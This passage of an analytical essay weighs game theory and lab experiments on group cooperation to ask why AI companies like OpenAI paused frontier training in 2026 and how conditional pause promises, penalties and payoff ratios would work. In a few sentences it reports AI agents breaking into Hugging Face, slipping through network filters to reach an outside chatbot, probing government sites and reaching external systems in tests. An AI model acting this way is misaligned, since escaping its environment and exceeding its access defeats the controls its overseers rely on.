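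### What made OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's August pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that. OpenAI said it paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because a coming model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It didn't mention what rivals were doing or ask them to pause too.

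OpenAI had reason to expect that its main rival, Anthropic, would not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A promise to pause only if rivals do would not have required OpenAI to stop.

The September pause also followed an accident. On September 20, an AI agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot outside, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). This condition doesn't depend on rivals. The pause ended on October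 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

Rivals may still have played an indirect part in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. The day before, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. Such statements could have made pausing seem less risky, but they can't explain the August pause, which came first.

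A company in a prisoner's dilemma might still pause alone, partly because a short pause loses it little. Two weeks is about 2% of a two-year race, and in the invented example a company that paused alone for that long would lose only about 0.6 out of a possible prize of 100. Carrying on can also hurt the company. Andrew Freedman, the head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. For a few weeks after an accident, pausing may be the better choice whatever rivals do.

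OpenAI reported that its pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring will keep using that computing power after a pause ends, whether or not competitors do the same. So OpenAI was willing to bear some competitive disadvantage. But a two-week pause after an accident is much easier than a year-long pause over a danger that hasn't yet caused any harm, and only a long pause would give rivals time to take the lead.

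Anthropic seems to have responded similarly to its own incidents. After finding that its models had reached outside systems during security tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the same Chinese report.

### Do companies behave like people in a laboratory?

In most of the experiments behind the payoff ratios, individuals played each other, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in *Beyond the Group Mind*, all in situations that mix common and conflicting interests. They attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups. If so, organisations may respond more strongly than individuals both to the loss from being exploited and to the gain from defecting.

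Competition also depends on whether the opponent is a person or a group. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* reports that competition was lowest between two individuals, highest between two groups, and intermediate when a person faced a group, whichever side made the choice. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, McGlynn and Harding (2009) had 487 students play ten rounds against another individual or a group of two to eight people, and also found more cooperation between individuals. Drigotas, Currey and colleagues found in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that the gap between individuals and groups was as large with three players as with two.

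Cooperation rates from experiments with individuals are therefore probably too optimistic for companies. But a group of students who have just met isn't much like a company either. Companies have boards, lawyers and regulators, and some of their employees may want to slow down more than their managers do. Most of the research on groups has used the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, so it is less informative if the AI race is a stag hunt.

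A conditional promise to pause is less likely to take effect when a company has several competitors. If a company will pause only when four rivals do, and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the condition is met only 41% of the time. Some of those rivals may not have agreed to anything. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, mainly China. A larger slowdown would leave American companies cooperating against a defector.

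The companies also differ from the players in most experiments in that they are not in equal positions. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. Suppose that a mutual pause in the invented example preserves the leader's advantage, so that the leader can expect 70 and the follower 30, while a mutual race gives each an even chance and an expected payoff of 35. The follower then prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, and verification will not change that. It would need a share of the benefits worth at least 5 more before a pause became attractive.

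Everyone in a laboratory game sees the same payoff table, but developers and governments disagree about what the payoffs are. Amodei fears that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Condon reports that Donald Trump considers such fears overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

When developers disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, the less worried one can exploit the other's pause. In the invented example, a company that puts the loss from a catastrophe at 800 should pause whatever its rival does. If it pauses, a rival that puts the loss at 100 expects 80.5 from racing and 50 from pausing, so it races. Evidence that convinced the rival of the danger would help more here than a better promise from the first company, which is already convinced.

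Finally, the stakes are far higher than any researchers have tested. Yamagishi and colleagues' participants could earn at most about $37.50 from a game. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has described its potential market as worth $30 trillion, about 800 billion times as much. The comparison is rough, because a market isn't a prize in a game. Theories of why people cooperate make different predictions about what would happen at such high stakes.

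### Why use the ratios anyway?

Many of the conclusions above don't depend on companies behaving like students. For any player that prefers more to less, the payoffs imply that a matching rival removes the temptation to race and that a delay of more than 1/(1 + g) brings it back. The experiments are needed only to estimate how often players will cooperate. They are a poor guide to the exact rate, but they are more useful for predicting whether cooperation will rise or fall when the payoffs change. Across thousands of varied studies, people cooperated more when the K-index was higher, and it would be surprising if companies did the opposite.

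Ratios also make it possible to compare policies when nobody knows the absolute stakes. Two people may disagree about whether winning the race is worth a billion dollars or a trillion and still agree that it is worth twice as much as a shared pause. That ratio is enough to estimate how quickly inspectors must detect a violation.

Payoff ratios can't entirely replace the absolute amounts. In the invented example, a developer gains 30.5 by racing alone, so a penalty just above that removes the incentive to defect. If the prize and the loss from a catastrophe both grow tenfold, every ratio in the original game stays the same, but the gain from defecting becomes 305, and the old penalty removes only about a tenth of it. A fixed fine would therefore deter less as AI became more valuable, while a fine set as a share of the violator's profits could grow with the gain.
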